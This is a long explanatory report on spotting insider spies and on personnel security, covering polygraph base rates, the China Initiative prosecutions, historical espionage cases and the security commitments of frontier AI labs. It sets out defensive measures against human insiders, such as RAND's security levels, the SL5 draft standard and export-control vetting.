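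A pass on the strict setting is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Before the test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Afterward, 8 of the 9,959 people who passed are spies, or about 1 in 1,245. An employer who gave someone more access because of that pass would repeat the FBI's mistake with Lee.

The committee concluded that polygraphs are too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It thought they might still deter some people from spying and lead others to confess, because people believe the test works. It also warned that spies can learn to alter their responses, and that innocent people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or know the examiner suspects them. The committee found no better test to follow a failed polygraph, so it advised agencies that use polygraphs to treat a failure only as a reason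 to investigate further.

### The same test in a lab and a small group

These error rates can be applied to an organization of any size. The number of spies caught is the number of people tested, times the share who are spies (the base rate), times the share of spies the test detects. The number of false positives is the number of innocent people tested times the share of them the test wrongly flags.

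With the same base rate of 1 in 1,000, a lab of 1,000 people would have, on average, one spy and 999 innocent employees. The sensitive setting would catch 0.8 spies (1 × 0.8) and flag about 160 innocent people (999 × 0.16). A group of 30 would have, on average, 0.03 spies and 29.97 innocent members. The same setting would catch 0.024 spies (0.03 × 0.8) and flag about 4.8 innocent people (29.97 × 0.16).

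| People tested | Spies expected | Caught (sensitive) | Innocent flagged (sensitive) | Caught (strict) | Innocent flagged (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 160 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.024 | 4.8 | 0.006 | 0.12 |

A group of 30 that used the sensitive setting would therefore put about five innocent colleagues under suspicion. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging at least one innocent person is over 99%. Testing everyone in 42 such groups would catch about one spy and flag about 200 innocent people. On the strict setting, a group would probably flag nobody, whether or not it had a spy.

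Nobody knows the real base rate of spies in AI research, and it may be higher than 1 in 1,000 at organizations that foreign services particularly want to enter. At 1 in 100, screening the group of 30 would catch 0.24 spies on average and still flag nearly five innocent people, or about 20 false positives for every spy caught.

The same calculation applies to an alert for unusual downloads, a list of suspicious behaviors or a manager's instinct about people, and few of these have a measured error rate. A check applied to everyone must either be extremely accurate or do very little harm to the people it wrongly flags. Asking 160 employees to explain a file transfer is a nuisance, but suspending them all would be a disaster for the lab and most of them.

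A failed polygraph is stronger evidence if investigators start from evidence that a leak happened. Suppose records show that one of ten people must be responsible. Testing all ten on the sensitive setting would produce, on average, 0.8 true positives and 9 × 0.16 = 1.4 false positives, so someone who failed would have a better than one in three chance of being the leaker. The American codebreakers gave MI5 a starting point like this in 1949, with a cable about a trip that Fuchs had made and Rudolf Peierls had not. The W-88 investigators thought they had one too, but they had mistakenly excluded most of the possible sources.

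### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prevent and prosecute thefts of American technology for China's benefit. The department said that, as of August 2020, about 80% of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. The initiative also included cases against academics whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for US research grants.

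The China Initiative's supporters were responding to a real problem. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a single Chinese system that includes hacking, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. Xu was convicted in 2021, while the initiative was running.

The share of Economic Espionage Act defendants with Chinese names had risen long before 2018. The act covers both trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, Kim (2018) found that 17% of people charged under it from 1997 to 2009 were of Chinese descent, compared with 52% afterward. The increase sped up under the first Trump administration, according to *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a summary by the Stanford research center SCCEI of a study of 384 individual defendants. Both studies inferred ethnicity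 from names, which don't show citizenship.

The increase could mean that more people were stealing for China, that investigators were looking harder at people of Chinese descent, or both. Kim's data cannot separate these explanations. It would help to know how many people of each background worked with valuable trade secrets, and how many of those the FBI investigated had done nothing wrong.

### Three professors

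Three of the best-known academic cases collapsed. Prosecutors did not charge any of the three men with espionage or with stealing secrets.

| | What prosecutors said he had hidden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Ties to a Chinese university while he had NASA grants | Jury deadlocked in June 2021; judge acquitted him that September |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Chinese connections relevant to a grant | Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022 |
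| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | A professorship at Fuzhou University | Appeals court reversed his last conviction in July 2024 |

*Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) reported that Hu's judge found prosecutors had given no convincing evidence that he intended to defraud NASA. Prosecutors had planned to retry him. The university later restored his tenured post and gave him laboratory space and $300,000 to restart his research, according to the Associated Press. He had been out of his laboratory for about two years.

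Chen's case ended when prosecutors obtained new information about whether his alleged omissions had mattered to the agency reviewing his grant. They concluded that they could no longer meet their "burden of proof at trial", according to *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins*.

Tao's case began when a visiting scholar, angry with him over credit on a paper, demanded $300,000 and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy" if he refused. When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip, then impersonated other people to make further accusations. Judge Moritz recounted this in the appeals court's opinion, *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), and noted that the FBI found no evidence of espionage.

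Accusations, like references, are easy to overcount. The FBI seemed to have several informants but had only one, who held a grudge. Investigators cannot ignore anonymous tips, since Frits Veerman's calls about A. Q. Khan were anonymous too. But they can check whether the reports are independent and whether the accuser has a dispute with the accused.

Tao had hidden his work in China, though. In 2018 he was setting up a laboratory at Fuzhou University, which had offered him a five-year, full-time position, but he left the disclosures section of his annual form at Kansas blank. He had also asked one colleague about splitting his time with a university in Germany, rather than China. The appeals court assumed that the form was false but still reversed the conviction. A false statement is a crime under this law only if it could influence a government decision, and both federal agencies had already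 awarded Tao's grants when he signed the form. A dissenting judge thought it was enough that agencies would want such information when awarding grants.

Of the ten charges against him, prosecutors dropped two, the jury acquitted him of four, the trial judge threw out three convictions and the appeals court threw out the last. The final ruling came almost five years after his arrest. Like Lee, he had broken a rule that his employer was entitled to enforce, and he faced a response designed for a spy. The university could have dealt with a hidden second job through its own conflict-of-interest policy.

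### Why the department ended it

Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, closed the China Initiative on February 23, 2022, after a three-month review. In the speech announcing the closure, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he defended the people who had worked on it, saying that "genuine national security concerns" had driven their actions. He called China's government a greater threat than any other and cited four recent espionage prosecutions, as well as thefts of semiconductor technology and seeds. He said the department was pursuing the Chinese government and its agents, not people of Chinese descent.

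But Olsen accepted that grouping cases by country had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to anything involving China. Academics had told him that the grant cases were producing a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists, though he gave no figures for how many researchers had left the country or changed their work. He treated the loss of trust as a security problem because it alienated the communities that China's government targets.

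The department kept bringing such cases, but Olsen said that his division would supervise academic prosecutions more closely and consider whether the person had intended to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether it related to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure would be less likely to face charges. That gives someone in Tao's position a reason to come forward. J. Robert Oppenheimer had no such reason once he had waited several months to report the approach from Haakon Chevalier.

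### What nationality predicts

Suspicion based on nationality would affect a large part of American AI research. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to a Georgetown research center cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. China is the largest source of elite researchers trained abroad. This is a practical issue for labs, since a Commerce Department letter in June 2026 briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

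Foreign origin is a poor test for spies. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people has the same 70% share of staff of foreign origin, and one spy who is certain to be among those 700. Flagging all of them would put 699 innocent people under suspicion along with the spy. The polygraph on its sensitive setting, which the National Research Council considered unacceptable, flagged about 200 innocent people for each spy it caught. Flagging only Chinese nationals would shorten the list but miss anyone working for another country or for themselves.

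Nationality would have revealed more in some of the earlier cases than in others. It would have been almost useless for identifying the Soviet Union's sources. Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer were Americans, Kim Philby was British and Fuchs was a German refugee. George Koval was a Soviet citizen, but his Army papers listed him as coming from Iowa.

The connection is closer in the more recent cases. Khan was Pakistani and took what he learned to Pakistan, and Ding was a Chinese national who planned a company in China. Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has not been tried, is a Saudi with Saudi contacts. Excluding everyone from their countries would have kept all three out, along with every honest colleague from those countries. These few cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how many honest colleagues that would have been.

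Nationality and family ties are better at predicting whom a foreign service will approach than how that person will respond. Xu chose mostly people with connections to China, but their responses differed. Arthur Gau, the Honeywell engineer, broke export law, while the Boeing specialist stopped replying. An employer can warn the employees a recruiter is likely to contact and offer help if someone pressures their relatives. Employees who think their employer already suspects them because of where they were born have less reason to report an approach.

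## What the cases have in common, and how they compare with larger studies

Ten of the cases have enough detail to compare, though nobody has shown that Wen Ho Lee passed his files to anyone, and Abdulrahman Alfozan has not stood trial. Discovery times run from the first known copying or disclosure (for George Koval, from his arrival at Oak Ridge) until someone identified the person. The last column is a judgment made with hindsight.

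| Case | Route in | Who vouched or cleared | Warning signs known at the time | How it came out | Time to discovery | Control most likely to have limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Volunteered after joining | Peierls, then MI5 three times | Report of Communist Party membership | Decoded Soviet cables | 7–8 years | A fresh look at the old report before each new post |
| Hall | Volunteered after joining | Harvard tutor; project clearance | Left-wing student group | Decoded Soviet cables | About 5½ years | Narrower access for junior scientists |
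| Greenglass | Recruited by family | Project clearance | Young Communist League (unclear if known) | Another spy's confession | About 5½ years | Narrow access, which already limited it |
| Koval | Planted | Army, after a cursory check | None noticed | FBI inquiry into someone else | About 10 years | A call to a supposed past employer |
| Seborer | Unknown | Army | Communist associations, flagged in 1949 | FBI informants | About 10 years | Unclear |
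| Khan | Volunteered after joining, by the usual account | Dutch security service, on a records search | Odd interest in centrifuges; a colleague's hints | Officials' suspicions, then Pakistan's enrichment plant | About 1 year to suspicion, 5 to confirmation | Keeping him to the work his clearance covered |
| Lee | No known recruiter | Los Alamos; the FBI closed an inquiry in 1984 | Alert on his copying; unreported contact | Espionage investigation | 5–6 years | Checking the alert once he was a suspect |
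| GE engineer | Courted by an intelligence officer | GE | None that coworkers saw | Not disclosed | 5 months | Asking who was hosting and paying |
| Ding | Acted for himself | Google | None at hiring | His appearance in Beijing as a chief executive | 19 months | An earlier review of his uploads |
| Alfozan (alleged) | Unknown | OpenAI | None that anyone acted on | Staff found a recorder | About a month | A lock on the conference room |

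### Patterns and exceptions

Somebody recorded a warning about Fuchs, about Seborer in 1949 and about Lee's copying, and somebody else set each one aside. Nobody had a warning about Koval or Ding when they got their access. Hindsight also makes the recorded warnings look more reliable than they were. Oppenheimer's file was full of warnings, but he kept the secrets. A warning's value depends on how many loyal people have similar ones in their files. Because spies are rare, warnings can point mostly to innocent people, as even a fairly accurate polygraph does.

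Organizations also have ordinary reasons for not acting. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), written for managers of nuclear sites, describes Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who defended suicide bombers to his colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing an officer was slow and laborious, and the Army wanted to keep people with his specialty. It also destroyed the detailed personal file kept at each posting when an officer moved on, and the formal evaluations that survived were all positive. Britain had similarly left out its doubts about Fuchs when it sent the Americans its conclusion about him.

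Wide access made several of the losses worse. Khan's work gradually expanded beyond what his clearance covered, while Koval's and Ding's jobs gave them broad access from the start.

People can also have access to sensitive material without anyone realizing it. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a Washington transcription company who had no security clearance but whose work included tearing up classified testimony. In 1985 he took a pile of it home and offered it to the Soviets.

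Colleagues who had noticed something usually said little. Veerman kept his remarks vague, Skinner spoke up about Fuchs only after the arrest, and one of Ding's coworkers scanned Ding's badge for him. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, acted immediately when they found a recorder. Reporting a strange device is much easier than reporting a friend because it does not require accusing anyone.

Codebreakers, informants and other people's confessions exposed the five Soviet sources, years after the secrets had been passed on. Security staff at the sources' own laboratories caught none of them. Google did better with Ding, but it detected only his last uploads on its own. OpenAI is the clearest case of an organization finding the problem itself, though the alleged recording had already gone on for weeks.

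### Herbig's 209 Americans

Herbig studied 209 American citizens who began spying, or trying to, between 1947 and 2015, drawing mainly on press accounts and books. Most of the ten cases above fall outside her sample, because Fuchs, Khan, Ding and Alfozan were not American citizens and the other wartime spies started before 1947. Overlap between the two groups therefore doesn't explain why her figures agree with the cases where they do.

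| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Share of recruits brought in by family or friends | 21% | 44% | 41% |
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Had money as a motive | 41% | 45% | 28% |

Across all three periods, 120 (58%) of the 207 people whose route into espionage Herbig could classify were volunteers. Training staff to recognize a recruiter doesn't address these cases, because no recruiter was involved. Of the 87 recruits, 30 were recruited through a relative or friend, as Greenglass was. This is a problem for a group that admits people through personal ties, because the ties people use to recommend someone can also be used to recruit them for espionage.

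Herbig's figures suggest that money has not replaced belief as the main motive for spying, although Fuchs and Hall acted from ideology and Ding apparently for his own gain. In her most recent group, 68% received no payment, so a check of bank accounts would have found nothing useful on most of them. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22%. PERSEREC, the Defense Department research center that published Herbig's work, reported in 2008 that offenders since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalized citizens with foreign ties. Still, 65% of American spies were native born, according to Secrecy News.

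The cases also differ in what the insider took. Hall could explain how implosion worked, while Lee and Ding copied thousands of pages of files. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined US Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017 and found that 73% of the insiders used no technology to remove material. Most often they hid it in a bag or their clothing, and eleven memorized it. The share using no technology is probably lower at an AI group, which keeps little on paper, but network monitoring would not have caught those eleven memorizing material.

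### Broader samples of insiders

Britain's 2013 Insider Data Collection Study covered a wider range of conduct, including leaks, theft, corporate espionage and employees who altered internal processes for their own ends. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) reports that three-quarters of the incidents in the study came from employees who had no malicious intent when they joined, many of whom had been there for some years. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, reports that only 6% of the incidents were deliberate infiltrations, which leaves about a fifth in neither group.

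Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders in its collection, or 14.0%, which implies a total of roughly 1,100. Competitors had recruited or induced 29. The recruited share was three times as high among Herbig's spies, at 42%, probably because a spy needs someone to give the secrets to, while a fraudster can often work alone. Figures for insiders in general may therefore understate how much recruitment matters to a group that holds secrets a foreign state wants.

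Bunn and Sagan offer lessons rather than percentages, drawn from a 2011 workshop on failures in intelligence agencies, armies, banks, casinos and other organizations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2014), which published their guide, counts ten case studies in it. The guide's first lesson is that managers tend to believe insiders are a problem only in other organizations, particularly when they regard their own staff as a carefully screened elite. Managers also assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy (the "halo effect"). Both descriptions fit Fuchs's colleagues, and they would fit many small research groups.

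Their second lesson is that background checks will not solve the problem, partly because people change. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee of a Russian plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Checks can also fail because honest people can be coerced. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland used a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people for a sensitive action, so two managers had to open the vault together. In 2004, thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

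These lessons only partly apply to espionage. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) lists case chapters on the Fort Hood shooting, the anthrax letters and attacks by Afghan forces on their allies. People planning violence may give themselves away more than people who want to keep a job and copy files.

### Whether colleagues report

Most evidence on reporting comes from asking people what they would do, or from reconstructing what they failed to do. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment that tested reporting directly. In 2020, psychologists at MITRE, a US research organization, sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area, posing as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. They adapted the three messages from ones that real adversaries had used, and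 each went further than the last. At most 39% of the employees reported the approach.

A 39% reporting rate is low for something that was easy to report and implicated no colleague. People presumably report friends less often. But a company does not need everyone to report. If a recruiter contacts five people and each independently has a 39% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. With a single target, the chance is 39%. Xu Yanjun approached people at several companies, so each company depended on very few people to report him, and companies that did not share reports could not have seen the pattern.

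Paul Martin, a British security specialist quoted in *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, argues that staff will not use a reporting channel unless they trust it to handle information sensitively and lead to a sensible response. Veerman's case supports this argument. He expected his managers to protect Khan, and he lost his job after he reported.

### Disgruntlement

Findings differ on how often a grievance comes before an insider act. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, updated in October 2024, quotes the British study as finding some disaffection in "many insider cases". Carnegie Mellon University counted signs of disgruntlement in only 51 insiders, or 4.6%. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since the British study included people who had merely disengaged from their employer. Disengagement is also easier to see once investigators start looking for a motive.

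NPSA also describes a path to insider acts in which a person who copes badly with stress comes under pressure and behaves in worrying ways, and the employer then ignores the behavior or handles it badly. CREST, a British center for security research, links organizational change to a sense of unfair treatment, and says that minor misconduct such as wasting time or withholding knowledge can develop into serious insider acts. A CIA article on the psychology of espionage names three conditions for entering it: personality problems, a crisis and an easy opportunity.

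These accounts are plausible, but they mostly describe people who went on to do harm. Stress and resentment are common, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many resentful employees did no harm. Fuchs and Hall also fit the pattern poorly, since neither seems to have held a grudge against his laboratory. An employee's unhappiness is a good reason for a manager to offer help, but it gives very little reason to suspect espionage.

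### Spies nobody caught

Every one of these samples leaves out the spies who were never discovered. Herbig acknowledges that more cases exist than the public record contains. PNNL, a US national laboratory, says that research on insiders has "no ground truth", meaning that nobody has a full list of actual spies to test a theory against.

This affects the trends as well as the totals. Herbig's data ended in 2015, which may explain part of the fall in long espionage careers, from 37% to 18%, that she calls heartening. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years by then, and anyone who started in the 1990s and was still undetected is missing altogether. The ten cases have the same problem. The wartime spies took five to ten years to find and the recent ones took months. Computer logs may have made detection faster, or the slow cases from the 2020s may not have surfaced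 yet.

The 6% figure for infiltration probably misses competent plants. Suppose organizations catch half of the insiders who turned after joining but only a tenth of the plants. For every 100 insiders caught, including 6 plants, there would be 60 plants and 188 others in total, so plants would make up 24% of all insiders. For plants to make up half, they would have to be about 16 times as hard to catch as the others. That seems unlikely in general, but less so for a frontier lab that a capable intelligence service has targeted.

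The figures also omit spies whom hiring checks turned away or deterred from applying. These checks may be part of the reason the share of plants is low, so the low share does not prove that the checks are useless.

Most of this evidence also comes from governments and large employers with formal vetting and security staff. AI safety groups are small, informal and often international, and many of their staff never go through a government clearance. Because these groups run fewer checks on new staff, plants could make up a larger share of their insiders, but nobody has measured this.

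### What hiring can reveal

Of the ten people, Koval is the one an ordinary hiring check would most likely have stopped. None of the others is known to have planned to spy when he was hired.

In the British figures, too, at least three-quarters of the risk arises after people join. In Herbig's most recent group, 84% were 30 or older when they began and half were at least 40, which suggests that many turned mid-career. Hiring checks are still worthwhile against false identities and invented histories, which Anthropic says it now encounters, but they cannot reveal debts, grievances or loyalties that develop later.

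Leaving is another point of risk. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer unhappy with his retirement terms, took Navy documents with him in 1989 and later tried to sell them for $100,000. Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer for the US Air Force, lost his access in 2011 and retired with material about the network that controls military satellites. He sold it for $5,000. Both buyers were undercover FBI agents. In the weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files he had uploaded earlier to his own computer.

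## Personnel security at frontier AI labs in 2025 and 2026

Most of the insiders in the earlier cases turned against their employer after they were hired, so frontier AI labs need controls that continue throughout employment. Security specialists have described such controls in detail for labs facing a major intelligence service. Frontier labs promise much less, and outsiders can check very little of what they do.

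### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about protecting model weights. The resulting report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds for staff |
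|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Regular training, and drills to find people who break the rules |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider-threat program, and fewer people with access to weights |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
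| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone |

Level 3 is the first of RAND's security levels that covers insiders. A lab can therefore meet every requirement of level 2 and still have little protection against an employee like Linwei Ding. An insider working for a foreign intelligence service is presumably harder to stop than one acting alone, because the service adds its own skills and money. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 out of reach.

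Some of the experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. A simple calculation supports the first group. If each of 20 people with access independently has a 1% chance of working for an outside party, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 200 people, it is about 87%.

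RAND suggests easing this conflict by having staff use a model through an interface that returns answers without releasing the weights. Most people who work with a model only need to run it, so hundreds of researchers could use it while only a few people could copy the weights.

Research methods are harder to protect because a colleague can explain many of them in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's levels to this problem, with compartmentalization as the main defense. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may know what and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. At level 4, technical barriers stop even a system administrator in one compartment from reading another's files, so a planted employee should be able to reach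 only one area of research. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

### The SL5 standard's five tiers of staff

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for personnel security at AI labs in the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that wants labs to be able to reach RAND's security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, who do not necessarily endorse the draft.

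The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to the most important models and to critical infrastructure.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form, with new checks every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
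| SenL-3 | The same form | More intensive | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive again | Two-person rule, and giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with new checks every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Special rules for those who look after weights, and restrictions after leaving |

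The form copies much of the SF-86, the US government's security clearance questionnaire, but a lab could check the answers only against sources that private companies may lawfully use. The gap between 13 and 18 months is small, so the tiers differ mainly in interviews, monitoring and duties.

Several of these rules address failures in the earlier cases. A lab would review each job's level every year and whenever the duties changed, which nobody did when A. Q. Khan began translating centrifuge reports. The rules that apply from SenL-3 up would have required the GE engineer to report his hosts in Nanjing and Ding to disclose his start-up. But both men had already broken their employers' rules, so they might have broken these too. The draft also lets people start work before vetting ends if other controls limit the risk.

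The two-person rule applies to sensitive operations on the models and to the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must hold SenL-5. Software enforces the rule, for example by splitting a key so that neither half works alone. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected systems. Anyone below SenL-5, including suppliers and SenL-4 staff, needs an escort there.

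If each of 20 people had a 1% chance of working for an outside party, the chance that at least one did would be 18%, and the chance that at least two did would be under 2%. Among 200 people, the chance of at least two would be about 60%, so the two-person rule protects much less when many people qualify. Two such people would also have to cooperate and work the same shift, which makes the danger smaller than these figures suggest. However, a foreign service could increase it by recruiting or threatening two colleagues together, as the Northern Bank thieves did. Labs can make this harder by changing the pairs often.

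The draft would also physically limit how fast data can leave the protected area, a control that works regardless of who the insider is. The draft does not yet set the limit, but at one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy out. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, so the people carrying those drives would need close supervision.

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt that it is enough for level 5. Labs may need classified contracts, information from government agencies or new legal powers. The draft also leaves open how to vet non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to the same standard, and whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois permit the monitoring it describes.

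Government help would give labs useful records, but those records would not be enough to decide whom to trust. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and George Koval all passed government checks.

### What the labs promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company says its models need. Before May 2025, one set of these safeguards, the ASL-3 Security Standard, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

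The new exclusion is much wider than the old one. Previously the standard excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, and now either condition is enough. The standard therefore no longer covers an ordinary engineer recruited by a foreign service, or a highly skilled insider who steals alone. It still covers a less skilled employee who steals for personal gain.

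Anthropic gave the reason in its February 2026 risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. It said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Limiting a promise to what the company can deliver is more useful than promising broader protection it can't provide. But people who read only that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 could easily assume that ASL-3 covered the insiders a foreign state is most likely to use.

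Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy that month, partly to make its decisions more transparent. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has sections on regular risk reports and outside review of them. These reviews could give the public better evidence about insider risk than a footnote does, if the reviewers see enough information.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less in 2025, according to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned level 2 security, which does not cover insiders. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models with similar dangers. Nevo helped write the RAND levels and was arguing for a large government program, so he had reason to stress the gap. Google DeepMind also published a new version of its framework that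 September. OpenAI's framework does say that safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", but this is a goal rather than a specific control.

### What they are known to do

The best public evidence of how labs handle personnel security comes from criminal cases. Google had badge checks, restricted files and network logs but still missed Ding's uploads for months. OpenAI found the recorder only after someone had allegedly been recording meetings for weeks.

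The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy. During work on one model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared areas of the office. The company had also introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms and moved some of its technology onto computers without an internet connection.

The shared code repository that former staff described in 2026 suggests looser controls. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can restrict who discusses a project faster than it can separate years of shared code. An employee excluded from those discussions might still have been able to read the code.

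No lab is known to have reached level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that even the best current practice falls short of it.

Legal requirements do not yet give the public much more information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, but set no minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers goes further by calling on signatories to protect against insider threats.

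*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that labs tell regulators how many people have each kind of access, how they vet staff for high-risk jobs and how many staff they have flagged. It also recommends keeping these reports confidential because the details could help a thief. That is reasonable, but the public would have to rely on regulators to judge whether a lab follows its own policy.

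### Government vetting and export controls

In early June 2026, a national security memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the US intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. According to Just Security, the agencies could help the companies vet personnel, among other things. An agency may know that a candidate's supposed employer is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no private background check would reveal.

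About a week later, on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. This made foreign staff much harder to employ. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation, but it could still impose similar ones on another model or lab.

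The letter extended the old "deemed export" rule, under which a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. AI models complicate the rule because they can produce controlled information on request. Someone testing whether a model can help design a weapon may receive such information even if the model itself is not controlled.

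Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under these rules, so a license requirement would not have applied to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI.

Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities handle deemed exports with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security argues that AI labs should use the same method but record prompts and model outputs, since a list of opened files would miss newly generated information.

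Under this approach, most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would undergo a review of their foreign travel, business ties and contacts with foreign officials. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. An existing US rule on defense technology similarly treats contacts with foreign officials as a better sign of risk than nationality alone, which fits the evidence that nationality is a poor test for spies.

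Some people would still need a license. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. For military technology, US policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. A lab might therefore have to keep a Chinese researcher out of some weapons-related tests, but it would not need to exclude them from all work with its models.

### California's limits on background reports

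Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must explain the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence. A company would not want to show a suspected agent what investigators had found. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive jobs.

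The serious drawback of both ideas is that a candidate who never sees the evidence cannot point out that it concerns someone with the same name, or that the accuser holds a grudge, as in Franklin Tao's case. If labs use secret findings at all, someone independent of both the lab and the investigators should be able to review them. For the great majority of jobs, the California rules seem worth the burden because they help catch mistakes.

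### What strict security costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to become noticeably inconvenient at level 3 and to change how a lab operates at levels 4 and 5. At level 4, employees would report personal relationships and let the company review what they post online. Level 5 could include travel bans and living quarters on site.

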